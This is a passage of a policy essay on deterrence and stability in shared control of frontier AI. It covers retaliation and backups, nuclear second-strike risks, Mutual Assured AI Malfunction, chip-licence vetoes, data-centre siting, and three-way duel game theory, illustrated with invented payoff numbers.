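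### Backups restore, but they don't punish

B could instead prepare to recover from an attack by spreading its chips over many sites and keeping copies of the weights in several vaults. This lowers *q*, because A would have to hit many more targets to stop the project. Spreading out the chips also makes them harder to seize.

But recovery does not harm the attacker. Without retaliation, *T* is only the resources needed to make the attack, which may be close to zero for a cyberattack. Mueller warns that if an attack takes few resources, even a tiny chance of success may tempt an attacker. A could also keep trying: if each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, ten attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

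Backup weights are also much less useful than backup chips. Suppose an attack destroys 95% of B's compute but every copy of the weights survives. B can still run a few copies of its existing model, but a training run that used to take three months on all its chips would now take five years. A would have trained newer models long before then. Storing another copy of the weights is cheap and building a spare data centre is very expensive, so members may be tempted to back up their weights but not their chips.

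### Threatening the weights themselves

A member might also threaten to destroy the shared weights if anyone attacks. Under a 2-of-3 rule, if B seizes the project, A and C can both destroy their parts of the key so that B can't decrypt the weights. The threat is credible because A and C would have little left to lose by then. But it would only deny B the model, not punish it for attacking, and it fails if B already has a decrypted copy or if C would rather sell B its part of the key.

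Threatening to *publish* the weights is more aggressive. If B attacks to have the best model to itself, publishing the model takes away that advantage. But B would still have its chips, while the victims might have lost theirs, so B could make better use of the published model than they could.

Publication would also hurt everybody else. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that the worst effect of advanced AI on national security may be to help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. Publishing a frontier model without safeguards could give them that help. A member that joined the agreement because it feared catastrophe would be reluctant to cause one in revenge, and its rivals would know this. The threat to publish is most believable from a reckless member, which is also the most likely to use it for extortion.

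### Could AI take away the nuclear second strike?

Of these responses, only nuclear retaliation would be devastating to a great power, so it matters whether states will still be able to retaliate this way as AI advances. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about this question for Foreign Affairs, described three ways a state could remove a rival's ability to retaliate. It could find and destroy all the rival's weapons, disable the command systems that launch them, or shoot down the missiles. They think nuclear deterrence will probably survive all three.

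Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a strong case that it may not. He argues that a disarming strike has been prohibitively expensive, not physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. A leading state could then afford several huge projects at once:

- Radar satellites could detect the wakes of moving submarines and follow mobile launchers on land. Laser satellites could find submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and underwater drones could then track them.
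- Tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit could shoot down whatever missiles survived the first strike.
- More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. This might reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, and leaders might then be less reluctant to order one.

In Pimpale's illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, stopping missiles would be cheaper, but a state without comparable AI would still pay the old prices for its defences.

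However, that would be a hundredfold fall. The tenfold fall Pimpale predicts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. His evidence for large savings includes the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. Eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three, so much of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives a reason to expect savings there. For example, a device that satellites use to orient themselves can cost over $100,000, while its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

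Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that an attacker has to get many things right at the same moment. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean that radar can't penetrate, and each may carry up to 200 warheads. Defenders can confuse an AI searching for their weapons by playing recordings of submarines underwater, building dummy launchers or hanging netting over roads. These methods are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

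Command systems have backups too. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may order the crew to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The interviewees say the United States is discussing a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Fearon adds that a state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities or send them by sea. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo for attacks by sea. He points out that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, so even a very capable AI would struggle to estimate the strike's chance of success. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could make military deception more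 effective, which would help the side that is hiding.

Destroying all of B's submarines and mobile launchers would be hard. Suppose B has 12 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and A has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, A has only a 32% chance of destroying them all. To reach the 95% in the earlier table, A would need a chance of more than 99.95% against each target. But the chances might not be independent, because a breakthrough that exposed one submarine could expose all of them.

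The two sides disagree partly about how effective an attack must be to be worth launching. Many academics think an attack that destroys 90% of a rival's weapons is still suicidal. American policy has long assumed that it matters a great deal whether a country loses two cities or 20. If a partial strike and missile defence reduced the harm from retaliation from 20 to 5 in the first inequality, the chance of success A needs would fall from 95% to 86%.

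They also disagree about speed. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have time to respond, but Winter-Levy notes that they might not notice if a state suddenly got much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. If AI progress were fast enough, a state could have a brief chance to attack before its rivals adapted. This seems the most plausible way for AI to undermine a well-protected nuclear force, though political leaders would still have to trust an untested system with their country's survival.

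Fear of a disarming strike can be destabilizing even if such a strike is impossible. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. Pimpale expects worried states to build more weapons, allow themselves less time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors detect an attack. Schelling's false alarms are most dangerous under these conditions.

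### What a secure deterrent does for the agreement

If nuclear deterrents survive, they may stabilise shared control mainly by making victory less valuable. Fearon argues that even a state with far better AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or coerce it on vital matters. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but have had little success forcing it to do anything important.

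This also makes secret cheating less attractive. In Aarne and Petrie's model, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, cutting *W* from 2 to 1.2 means a developer needs a 93% chance of winning to justify cheating, up from 56%. Attacking a rival's data centres becomes less attractive for the same reason.

The threat of retaliation only helps members that have nuclear weapons or a reliable protector. In the Intelsat-style plan, seven of the nine founders have no nuclear weapons and rely heavily for protection on the United States, which is also the host they would most need to deter.

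### Promising to leave deterrents alone

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals with what Aarne and Petrie call a *sovereignty guarantee*. The state would promise that its AI development won't threaten other states' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents, even if it becomes much richer and more advanced than them. This would give the others less reason to attack early, while letting the leader keep most of the benefits of its AI.

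One version is a promise not to develop technology that would defeat nuclear deterrents. Some of this technology is easy to name, such as advanced missile defence, which an earlier treaty restricted. But the most dangerous inventions may be ones nobody has thought of yet. To check for those, inspectors would have to monitor the leader's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie suggest this monitoring might be less hopeless if AIs running on secured chips did most of the research, but it would still be very intrusive.

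Another version is a promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that could threaten others. This promise would also protect states without nuclear weapons. Secured chips might verify that a drone's AI had been trained to refuse offensive missions. Aarne and Petrie consider this one of their most speculative ideas. Even defining an offensive mission is hard, since a state that bombed missile launchers in enemy territory could call it self-defence.

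Some of the technology in Pimpale's scenario shows how difficult this would be. Radar satellites that can follow ships and trucks have many ordinary uses, and a state could start using them to track missile launchers without changing anything an inspector could see from the outside.

A lagging state may refuse a sovereignty guarantee even if it believes the leader is sincere, because by the time a new threat to its deterrent appeared, it could be so far behind that it had little leverage left. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect laggards to press early for a limit on the gap, such as a cap on compute or guaranteed access to the best models. Leaders would much prefer to promise restraint. Pimpale is pessimistic about a treaty because he thinks the leader would have no incentive to join one that benefits only the laggard. But the leader would gain something if the treaty made the laggard less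 likely to attack its data centres.

### Companies can't hit back

Mueller thinks most of his analysis could also apply to AI companies that attack their commercial rivals. A company can harden its data centres and keep backups, but it can't lawfully retaliate in kind, because sabotaging a rival's data centre would normally be a crime even if the rival had done the same first.

A company has to rely on courts and contracts instead, which work best when the gains from an attack are modest. In the earlier example, attacking was worth 0.8 to A. If a court has a 50% chance of identifying A and ruling against it, the penalty must be more than 1.6 to deter the attack. But if everything A owns is worth 1, bankruptcy limits its loss to that amount. The threat of prison for A's executives would add to the deterrent.

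Contracts could make some penalties faster. Each company might agree to forfeit a large deposit held by a neutral bank, or to be cut off by its chip supplier and cloud provider, if an arbitrator finds that it attacked another member. These penalties would still work if the victim had lost all its compute.

If the attacker is a foreign state, or a company that a foreign state protects, the victim has to ask its own government to respond. That government would weigh the damage against the risk of a wider conflict, and may decide that one company's data centre isn't worth that risk.

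## Does the threat of sabotage make the arrangement more stable or less?

States could threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than retaliate after an attack, when the damage may already be decisive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. They predicted that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and advised governments to organise the threat so that it restrains such bids without starting a war. Members of a shared project might also want the power to disable each other's work, but if the threat worked well enough, they might not need a shared project.

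### Acting before the project succeeds

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument in answer to critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work, could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. It might even defeat nuclear deterrence.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise to use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the AI.
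3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves.
4. Rivals can disrupt a project like this. Frontier data centres are huge and hard to put underground, most developers have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.
5. Rivals will therefore threaten any project that seems close to success, and a state that expects this has less reason to start one.

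A worried state might escalate from cyberattacks to covert physical damage, and use missiles only if those failed. Early attacks would also warn the rival about later ones. To control this escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, discuss which projects they would find intolerable, and gradually open their own projects to inspection. The original proposal also favours putting data centres in rural areas, where an attack would be less likely to kill civilians.

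Critics often object that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as a secure second strike and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state that expects its project to be sabotaged and fail has a reason not to start it, even if it would never find out who was responsible.

### What if the prize is enormous?

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how effective the sabotage would have to be. Suppose a state gets 1 if it holds back and *W* if it makes a successful bid for dominance. If rivals stop the bid, the state ends up with 1 − *k*, so *k* is what sabotage costs it compared with holding back. It does better to hold back if the chance that rivals stop it is above

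(*W* − 1) / (*W* − 1 + *k*)

| A successful bid is worth | Sabotage costs the bidder | Rivals' chance of stopping the bid must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 10 | 2 | 82% |

As the prize grows, the required chance approaches 100%. A leader who thinks superintelligence would bring almost unlimited wealth and power may therefore ignore any realistic threat. The danger of losing control of the AI lowers the required chance somewhat. If a bid that escapes sabotage has a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0, the 67% in the table falls to 44%. But the 95% falls only to 92%, so the most ambitious states are still the hardest to deter.

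Winning the race to AGI may also bring less than its supporters expect. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that building AGI wouldn't automatically give the United States or China geopolitical dominance. The winner would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes be unworkable. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to bid for dominance or to sabotage a rival's bid.

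Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND dispute the other term, *k*. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or rivals sabotage it. If so, *k* is close to zero and the state may as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. They add that rivals could aim their threats at the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and so push the racer towards safer ones. A racer that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions, and they doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected its rivals to respond this way.

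This is a fairly good case that sabotage could slow a race, but slowing a race is a more modest aim than preventing a bid. The objection also assumes that the alternative to racing is to stop. A state with a working share of a joint project could forgo a bid and still have frontier AI. It would lose that share by making a bid, so *k* would be larger and a weaker threat would deter it.

### Would anyone see it coming?

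In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the US and China can watch each other closely enough for MAIM to work. Counting chips and data centres can mislead, because better algorithms may matter as much. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 and had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for spies to report it, or they could miss it because it happened in one of many scattered laboratories. Spies who can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal some of its research, which gives the rival a strong reason to keep them out.

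A state might miss a new design and lose the race, or it might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 5% of the large projects a state watches are bids for dominance. If its analysts recognise 90% of those but also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless projects, only about a third of their alarms will be correct.

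Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene, and that inspections would give more warning. The first point is true, but it doesn't show that MAIM helps. If governments come to see sabotage as a normal response, a leader may be more willing to order it in response to an uncertain warning. The second point depends on how fast the recursion is, because a year is probably enough time to notice it, confirm it and agree on a response, but a month may not be.

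Even with good information, a state has to decide how much of a rival's progress to tolerate. A developer could gradually hand its research over to AI systems, and no single step might seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say a large fleet of AIs designing their successors without human help would clearly cross the line. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

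However, everyone would notice a power grid failure, whereas an intelligence recursion happens inside a data centre and could look like ordinary research from the outside. Shared control makes violations easier to identify. If large training jobs need signatures from two of three members, then a large job that runs without them is a violation, and nobody has to judge how advanced the research has become. This rule would not catch a recursion made up of many small jobs, so the members would have to limit those as well.

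### Would a state go through with it?

States have sometimes accepted a loss of power without a major war. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power, and the United States didn't try to preserve its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s by attacking the Soviet Union. A state falling behind in AI might also do nothing, or not understand what was happening until it was too late.

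Hendrycks and Khoja think this is unlikely. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and they expect norms to change as the stakes become clear. For example, mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The historical cases also differ in what the declining power had to fear. Britain had little reason to think the United States would overthrow its government. China might feel less safe about an American superintelligence, though a believable promise of security or a share in the technology could make decline easier to accept.

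Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the forecast into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- The US will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

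Multiplying these personal judgements gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will happen. The first two claims together have a 42% chance, and on these estimates a damaging attack leads to American restraint only 60% of the time. That leaves about a 17% chance that China does serious damage and the US doesn't back down, whether it rebuilds in better protected sites or goes to war.

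Delaney gives some reasons for the US to give way. Most Americans would care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. A China frightened enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI, and an American president could present a slowdown as a safety measure. But hawks might see the slowdown as surrender, and China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so the US might think it was bluffing.

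Delaney assumes the US acts as a single decision-maker, although private companies currently make many of the important choices. In a MAIM crisis, those companies would mostly be targets. Their government would decide whether to back down, and might take control of their projects.

### When sabotage becomes a habit

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma that they play once. Both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. These invented payoffs have the same structure:

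| | B leaves A alone | B sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves B alone | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| A sabotages B | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both therefore choose sabotage and end up with 3 each, though they could have had 6.

MAIM's supporters hope for a very different outcome, in which each state sabotages only if the other makes a bid, so a state can stay safe through restraint. In the one-shot game, restraint doesn't protect a state, because its rival attacks anyway. B's threat can deter A only if A believes that B won't attack when A behaves. MAIM therefore needs reassurance as well as good weapons, and a state that routinely sabotages its rivals gives them no reason to hold back.

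Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, since Abraham and colleagues found that the threat of future punishment makes cooperation easier. One possible explanation is that damage accumulates. If sabotage this year weakens a rival in every later year, the rival is also less able to punish the sabotage.

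Finally, Root adds growing risks that both countries share, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. These could make cooperation worthwhile again. In the invented example, suppose that sabotage makes both sides more secretive and careless, so that each loses 2 whenever either attacks. A gets 5 by attacking alone and 6 if both hold back. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking too and −1 by holding back. The game is now a stag hunt, and A will hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will.

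But sabotage could reduce the shared danger, for example by stopping a reckless project before it gets out of control. In that case, concern about catastrophe would be a reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja have this kind of sabotage in mind, which is why their proposal depends so much on telling a reckless project from a harmless one.

### Easy to stop, easy to attack

MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. If a state could protect its data centres completely, nobody could stop it from making a bid for AI dominance. But a vulnerable project also invites attack from a rival that simply wants to get ahead.

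Suppose that a rival has an 80% chance of disabling any one data centre, that these chances are independent, and that it must disable every site to stop the project. A successful bid is worth 2 and the bidder loses 0.5 if it is sabotaged, so rivals need a 67% chance of stopping the bid to deter it. The last column uses the earlier rule for attacks on data centres, with a successful first strike also worth 2.

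| Sites | Chance of disabling them all | Does this deter a bid? | Expected retaliation needed to deter a first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Yes | 0.80 |
| 2 | 64% | Not quite | 0.64 |
| 3 | 51% | No | 0.51 |
| 5 | 33% | No | 0.33 |

Spreading the project over five sites makes an unprovoked attack much less tempting, but it also makes a bid for dominance much safer. The trade-off is less sharp in practice, because destroying three of the five sites might slow a bid enough for others to catch up. It still remains, since whatever protects the project from an aggressor also protects it from a rival acting in self-defence.

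The transition from one site to five could be the most dangerous time. If a rival can see that its chance of stopping the project will fall from 80% this year to 33% in two years, it has a reason to attack now. The same commitment problem gives a declining state a reason to fight early. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

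According to Delaney, someone who wants MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on and can use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Someone who would rather the US raced ahead should do almost the opposite, by hardening the data centres, spreading out training and promising severe retaliation.

Some RAND researchers favour resilience but do not want a race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the US to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however AGI develops. If resilience makes a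 state less afraid of coming second, that state has less reason to attack the leader. But a state that can withstand an attack can also keep racing during one, and its rivals may not be able to tell whether it intends to.

If a joint project leaves its security weak enough for members' spies to check what the host is doing, those spies may also be able to steal the weights. The members would be more protected against seizure but less protected against secret breach.

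### A veto in place of an attack

A mutual veto, Aarne and Petrie's less violent variant of MAIM, could ease this conflict between protecting the project and keeping it easy to stop. The members could protect the buildings against missiles and hackers as thoroughly as they liked and still stop the chips by letting the chips' licences run out.

A veto is also much safer than a missile strike when the alarm is false. If two alarms in three are mistaken, a state that responds with missiles will usually attack a harmless project. A member that withholds its signature can investigate and sign a week later, delaying everyone's work by only that week. Because a mistaken veto does little harm, members can act on weaker evidence, which partly makes up for the difficulty of detecting a bid for control in time.

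If a mistaken veto does little harm to a harmless project, however, a correct one also does little harm to a real bidder. If a halted bidder loses only 0.1, the veto must have a better than 91% chance of working to deter a bid when the prize is worth 2, and a 99% chance when it is worth 10. The members could increase the bidder's loss by agreeing that anyone caught making a bid forfeits a deposit or loses access to the shared model for a year. If that raised the loss to 0.5, a veto with a 67% chance of working would be enough when the prize is worth 2. The members would have to investigate before imposing the penalty, or they would punish developers for false alarms.

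Licences would also have to be short. If a recursion takes six months to give the host a decisive lead, a three-month licence could use up half of that time.

A member planning a bid would try to use chips that the veto doesn't cover. Aarne and Petrie list several ways to get them, including secretly making chips without the lock, stockpiling ordinary chips and diverting locked chips to a hidden site for tampering. They expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for such violations, much as they do with nuclear weapons. If an agency found a hidden data centre, the other members could demand its closure, impose sanctions or end their own restraint. Sabotage would be the last resort, so a veto makes sabotage less necessary but doesn't rule it out.

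The remaining threat of sabotage could help the veto, because a host that considered breaking the locks would know that the other members might turn to sabotage next. But if the other members could easily destroy the shared data centres, the host would have a reason to defend them against its partners, and its defences would look like preparations for a seizure. The members would probably do better to reserve the threat for undeclared sites and for shared sites where someone has disabled the veto.

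### One site that everyone can watch

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is a proposal to combine MAIM with shared control. An international organisation would hold most frontier compute in a few secure facilities, coordinate development there, and be able to cut off access to the chips. Each member state could also monitor the work and intervene, through collective off-switches or, in an extreme case, by acting alone.

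The most concentrated version of the arrangement would have a single site. Inspectors could watch all the work there, and any large cluster elsewhere would be suspicious. A member that destroyed the site would also lose its own share of the project, which it wouldn't if it attacked a rival's national data centre. For members that keep the agreement, compute is therefore safer at the site than on their own territory.

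Concentrating the chips at one site makes a small secret breach far more valuable to a cheat who follows it with an attack. Suppose the site holds a million chips and C has secretly built a cluster of 50,000. While the site is running, C has a twentieth of its compute and little hope of winning. If C destroys the site, it may have the most powerful cluster in the world. If the million chips were split equally among three sites, C would have to destroy all three to get the same advantage. If it destroyed only one, the other two would still have more than 13 times as many chips as C.

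States outside the project are another danger, because they have no share to lose. A joint project run by the US and its allies might reassure those allies but look to China like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. The site would then be an obvious target for outsiders, even though it served as a safeguard among its members. Admitting the most worried outsiders, or at least giving them access to the model and some way to inspect the site, would reduce this danger.

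A single site also lets its host seize everything. Three sites in different members' territories, all under the same veto, would avoid much of this risk. If an attacker had the earlier 80% chance of destroying each site, it would have only a 51% chance of destroying all three. The members could still stop the chips at all three by withholding signatures. Each site would need its own copy of the latest approved model and enough chips to run it, so that losing one wouldn't leave a member dependent on its rivals. Inspectors would have more places to visit, but three known sites are still much easier to watch than a national industry.

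## Is a contest among three safer than one between two?

Most of the attacks considered so far have one attacker and one victim. With three developers, one that disables a rival still has to face the other. This may make developers more reluctant to attack, but it also gives the weakest one a reason to stay out while the other two damage each other.

Game theorists study this problem with the truel, or three-way duel. Versions of it appeared in puzzle books by the 1930s. According to *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, Martin Shubik used a three-person duel in 1954 to ask who survives when everyone acts alone, and he coined the word "truel" in 1964. In a 1997 article summarised in Math Tourist's *Truel in the Sun* (2020), D. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams surveyed the main versions and found that small changes in the rules can completely change who survives.

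### The weakest player fires into the air

Futility Closet (2010), a website of puzzles and curiosities, poses a version in which A hits its target a third of the time, B two thirds of the time and C every time. They take turns firing in that order until one remains, and each wants to be the survivor. A's best first move is to fire at nobody.

The reason becomes clear by working backwards from the point where two players are left. Suppose the player about to fire has accuracy *x* and its opponent has accuracy *y*. The first player either hits at once or, if both miss, is back where it started. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, derives its chance of winning from this:

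*x* / (*x* + *y* − *xy*)

A wins against B 3/7 of the time if A fires first, but only 1/7 of the time if B does. If A fires first against C, it wins 1/3 of the time, because it gets just one shot.

Now suppose that A deliberately misses its first shot. B has to fire at C, because C would rather finish against A than against B and will shoot B if it gets the chance. Two things can happen:

- B hits C (a 2/3 chance), and A then fires first against B. This adds 2/3 × 3/7 = 2/7 to A's chance of surviving.
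- B misses (a 1/3 chance), C kills B, and A gets one shot at C. This adds 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

A's total chance of survival is 25/63, or about 40%. B survives if it hits C and then beats A, with a chance of 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, or 38%. C survives only if B misses and then A misses, with a chance of 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, or 22%.

If A fires at C instead, it will hit a third of the time, and B will then have the first shot at A. This adds 1/3 × 1/7 = 1/21 to A's chance of survival. The other two thirds of the time, A misses and is in the same position as if it had missed on purpose, which adds 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189. The total is 59/189, or 31%. Firing at B is even worse. If A hits B, C kills A, so A can survive only by missing, and its chance is 50/189, or 26%.

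A does best because B and C have to deal with each other first, and A then gets the first shot at the winner. C does worst because it is the player B most needs to remove. If C faced A alone and A fired first, C would survive two thirds of the time. Adding B cuts that to 22% and raises A's chance of survival from 33% to 40%. So a third player can make the weakest safer and the strongest much less safe. The fight is no safer overall, since it always ends with one survivor out of three, compared with one out of two in a duel.

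### Change the rules and the favourite changes

The table keeps the same accuracies and changes the rules. Each figure is a player's chance of surviving.

| Rule | A (hits 1/3) | B (hits 2/3) | C (always hits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, players may hold fire | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Fixed order, everyone must fire | 31% | 54% | 15% |
| Random order | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| Everyone fires at once | 78% | 0% | 15% |
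| One bullet each, fixed order, players may hold fire | 100% | 67% | 33% |

When everyone must fire, each player should aim at its stronger opponent. Math Tourist explains that the choice of target doesn't matter if the shot misses, and a hit leaves the player facing the weaker opponent. A should therefore fire at C. A sometimes hits, which leaves only A and B, with B to shoot next, so B gains the most from this rule.

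When the next shooter is chosen at random, C becomes the favourite because it no longer has to wait for the other two. But random order doesn't always make the strongest player the favourite. In an example of Shubik's that Ferguson repeats, players with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40% survive 30%, 33% and 37% of the time. The weakest player's advantage is common but far from universal. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral find that when the order is random, a player who never misses is the favourite over the largest range of accuracies for the other two.

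If everyone fires at once, C kills B in the first round while A and B both fire at C. A survives if either of them hits, which happens 7/9 of the time. Holding fire would now reduce A's chance to 2/3, because A can no longer wait to see who wins. (In the remaining 7% of cases, A and C kill each other and nobody survives.)

With one bullet each, A should again hold fire. B shoots at C, and if B misses, C shoots B, assuming C would rather remove the stronger of its two rivals. Either way, A and one other player survive. If A fired at C instead, its chance of survival would fall to 78%, because it would sometimes hit C and then face B without a bullet.

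The weakest player also depends on the other two fighting. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes a version in which nobody wins anything if all three hold fire in succession. If the two stronger players move before the weakest, they can both hold fire and leave the weakest to shoot first. In that equilibrium, the strongest player survives most often. The same game has a more familiar equilibrium in which the two stronger players shoot at each other, and the rules alone don't determine which equilibrium the players reach.

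### When would all three hold fire?

If each player cares only about their own survival, never shooting can be an equilibrium, because no player can improve on certain survival. The same holds for two players, so adding a third doesn't make the contest safer in this case.

Peace is harder to keep if each player also wants fewer rivals. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) studies three perfect shots who want above all to survive, and then to have as few other survivors as possible. When the number of rounds is fixed in advance, all three holding fire is never an equilibrium. Over several rounds, one player survives if they take turns firing, and none survive if they fire at the same time.

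The result changes if the players can enforce a pact. When all three fire at the same time, no player or pair of players could be sure of doing better by breaking an agreement not to shoot, because a player outside the group could shoot one of them at the same moment. This is close to what stable shared control means. But the agreement loses this protection when the players take turns, because the first shooter could kill one of the others before that player could fire.

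The fixed ending also matters because a player can shoot in the final round without fearing retaliation, which makes the earlier rounds dangerous too. Brams and Kilgour find in *Backward induction is not robust* (1998) that players shoot from the start if the number of rounds has a known limit, but may never shoot if it doesn't. Unlimited ammunition can help for the same reason. Suppose three players who never miss take turns, with no final round. If one kills another, the third kills the shooter, so nobody wants to shoot first. In a duel between two such players, whoever shoots first wins.

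This is the best argument that three rivals are safer than two, and it can be extended to players who sometimes miss. Suppose that peace is worth 1 to each player, being the only survivor is worth *W*, and being eliminated is worth 0. In a duel, C can eliminate its opponent for certain, so it gains by attacking whenever *W* is above 1. If there are three players and C kills B, A gets one shot at C before C can kill A. C then gains only if

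*W*(1 − *a*) > 1

where *a* is A's accuracy. With *a* at 1/3, *W* has to be above 1.5. B would need an even larger prize. It has to hit C and then beat A, which happens 8/21 of the time, so it gains only if *W* is above about 2.6. There is therefore a range of prizes, from 1 to 1.5, at which the third player keeps the peace.

C would choose to kill B because A is less likely to hit back, so the protection is only as strong as C's weaker rival. Raising A's accuracy from 1/3 to 1/2 would raise the limit on *W* from 1.5 to 2, but making B more accurate would do nothing to deter C. B therefore has a reason to help A defend itself, even though A is also a rival. This assumes that C can't eliminate both at once, which would leave nobody to shoot back.

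### From gunmen to AI developers

In a contest between AI developers, accuracy represents the chance that an attack permanently disables a rival's project. An attack that only takes a data centre offline for a week counts as a miss. Missing on purpose represents holding back, and the firing order represents the order in which developers are ready to attack. A single bullet might represent a secret software flaw that everybody patches once someone has used it. The same mathematics applies to companies and states, though courts make it much harder for a company to attack a domestic rival.

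Applied to AI developers, the truel predicts that the strongest developer will be the natural target, as long as the developer furthest ahead is also the most dangerous attacker. More rivals would increase the danger to that developer. Amengual and Toral point out that with *N* players, the best shooter faces *N* − 1 guns, so its chance of surviving falls as *N* grows.

A developer might therefore prefer not to look like the leader. In Ferguson's model, players choose their accuracies one after another before a truel with a random firing order. The first chooses 50%, the second chooses 100%, and the third does best by choosing slightly under 50%. The third player then wins about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for the second. But in a similar game where the weakest player fires first, the last to choose picks 100% and also wins about 42% of the time. So developers may have a reason to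 hide their strength from inspectors, but it depends on who can attack first.

The developer furthest behind gains by waiting if it expects the other two to fight and expects to have time to deal with the winner. Waiting is much less attractive if the leader will soon be able to disable both rivals at once. Waiting also doesn't help if the other two never fight, since the leader may then finish its project.

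Finally, a leader may offer shared control so that it stops being the target. Suppose the three are fighting over a prize worth 1. In the original truel, C can expect only 0.22, so it would gain a lot from an equal share. But A can expect 0.40 and would lose by accepting a third. Equal shares suit everyone only if fighting would destroy at least 16% of the prize, which would reduce A's expected winnings to a third. With a random firing order, C can expect 0.375, so C would refuse instead of A, unless fighting would destroy at least 11% of the prize.

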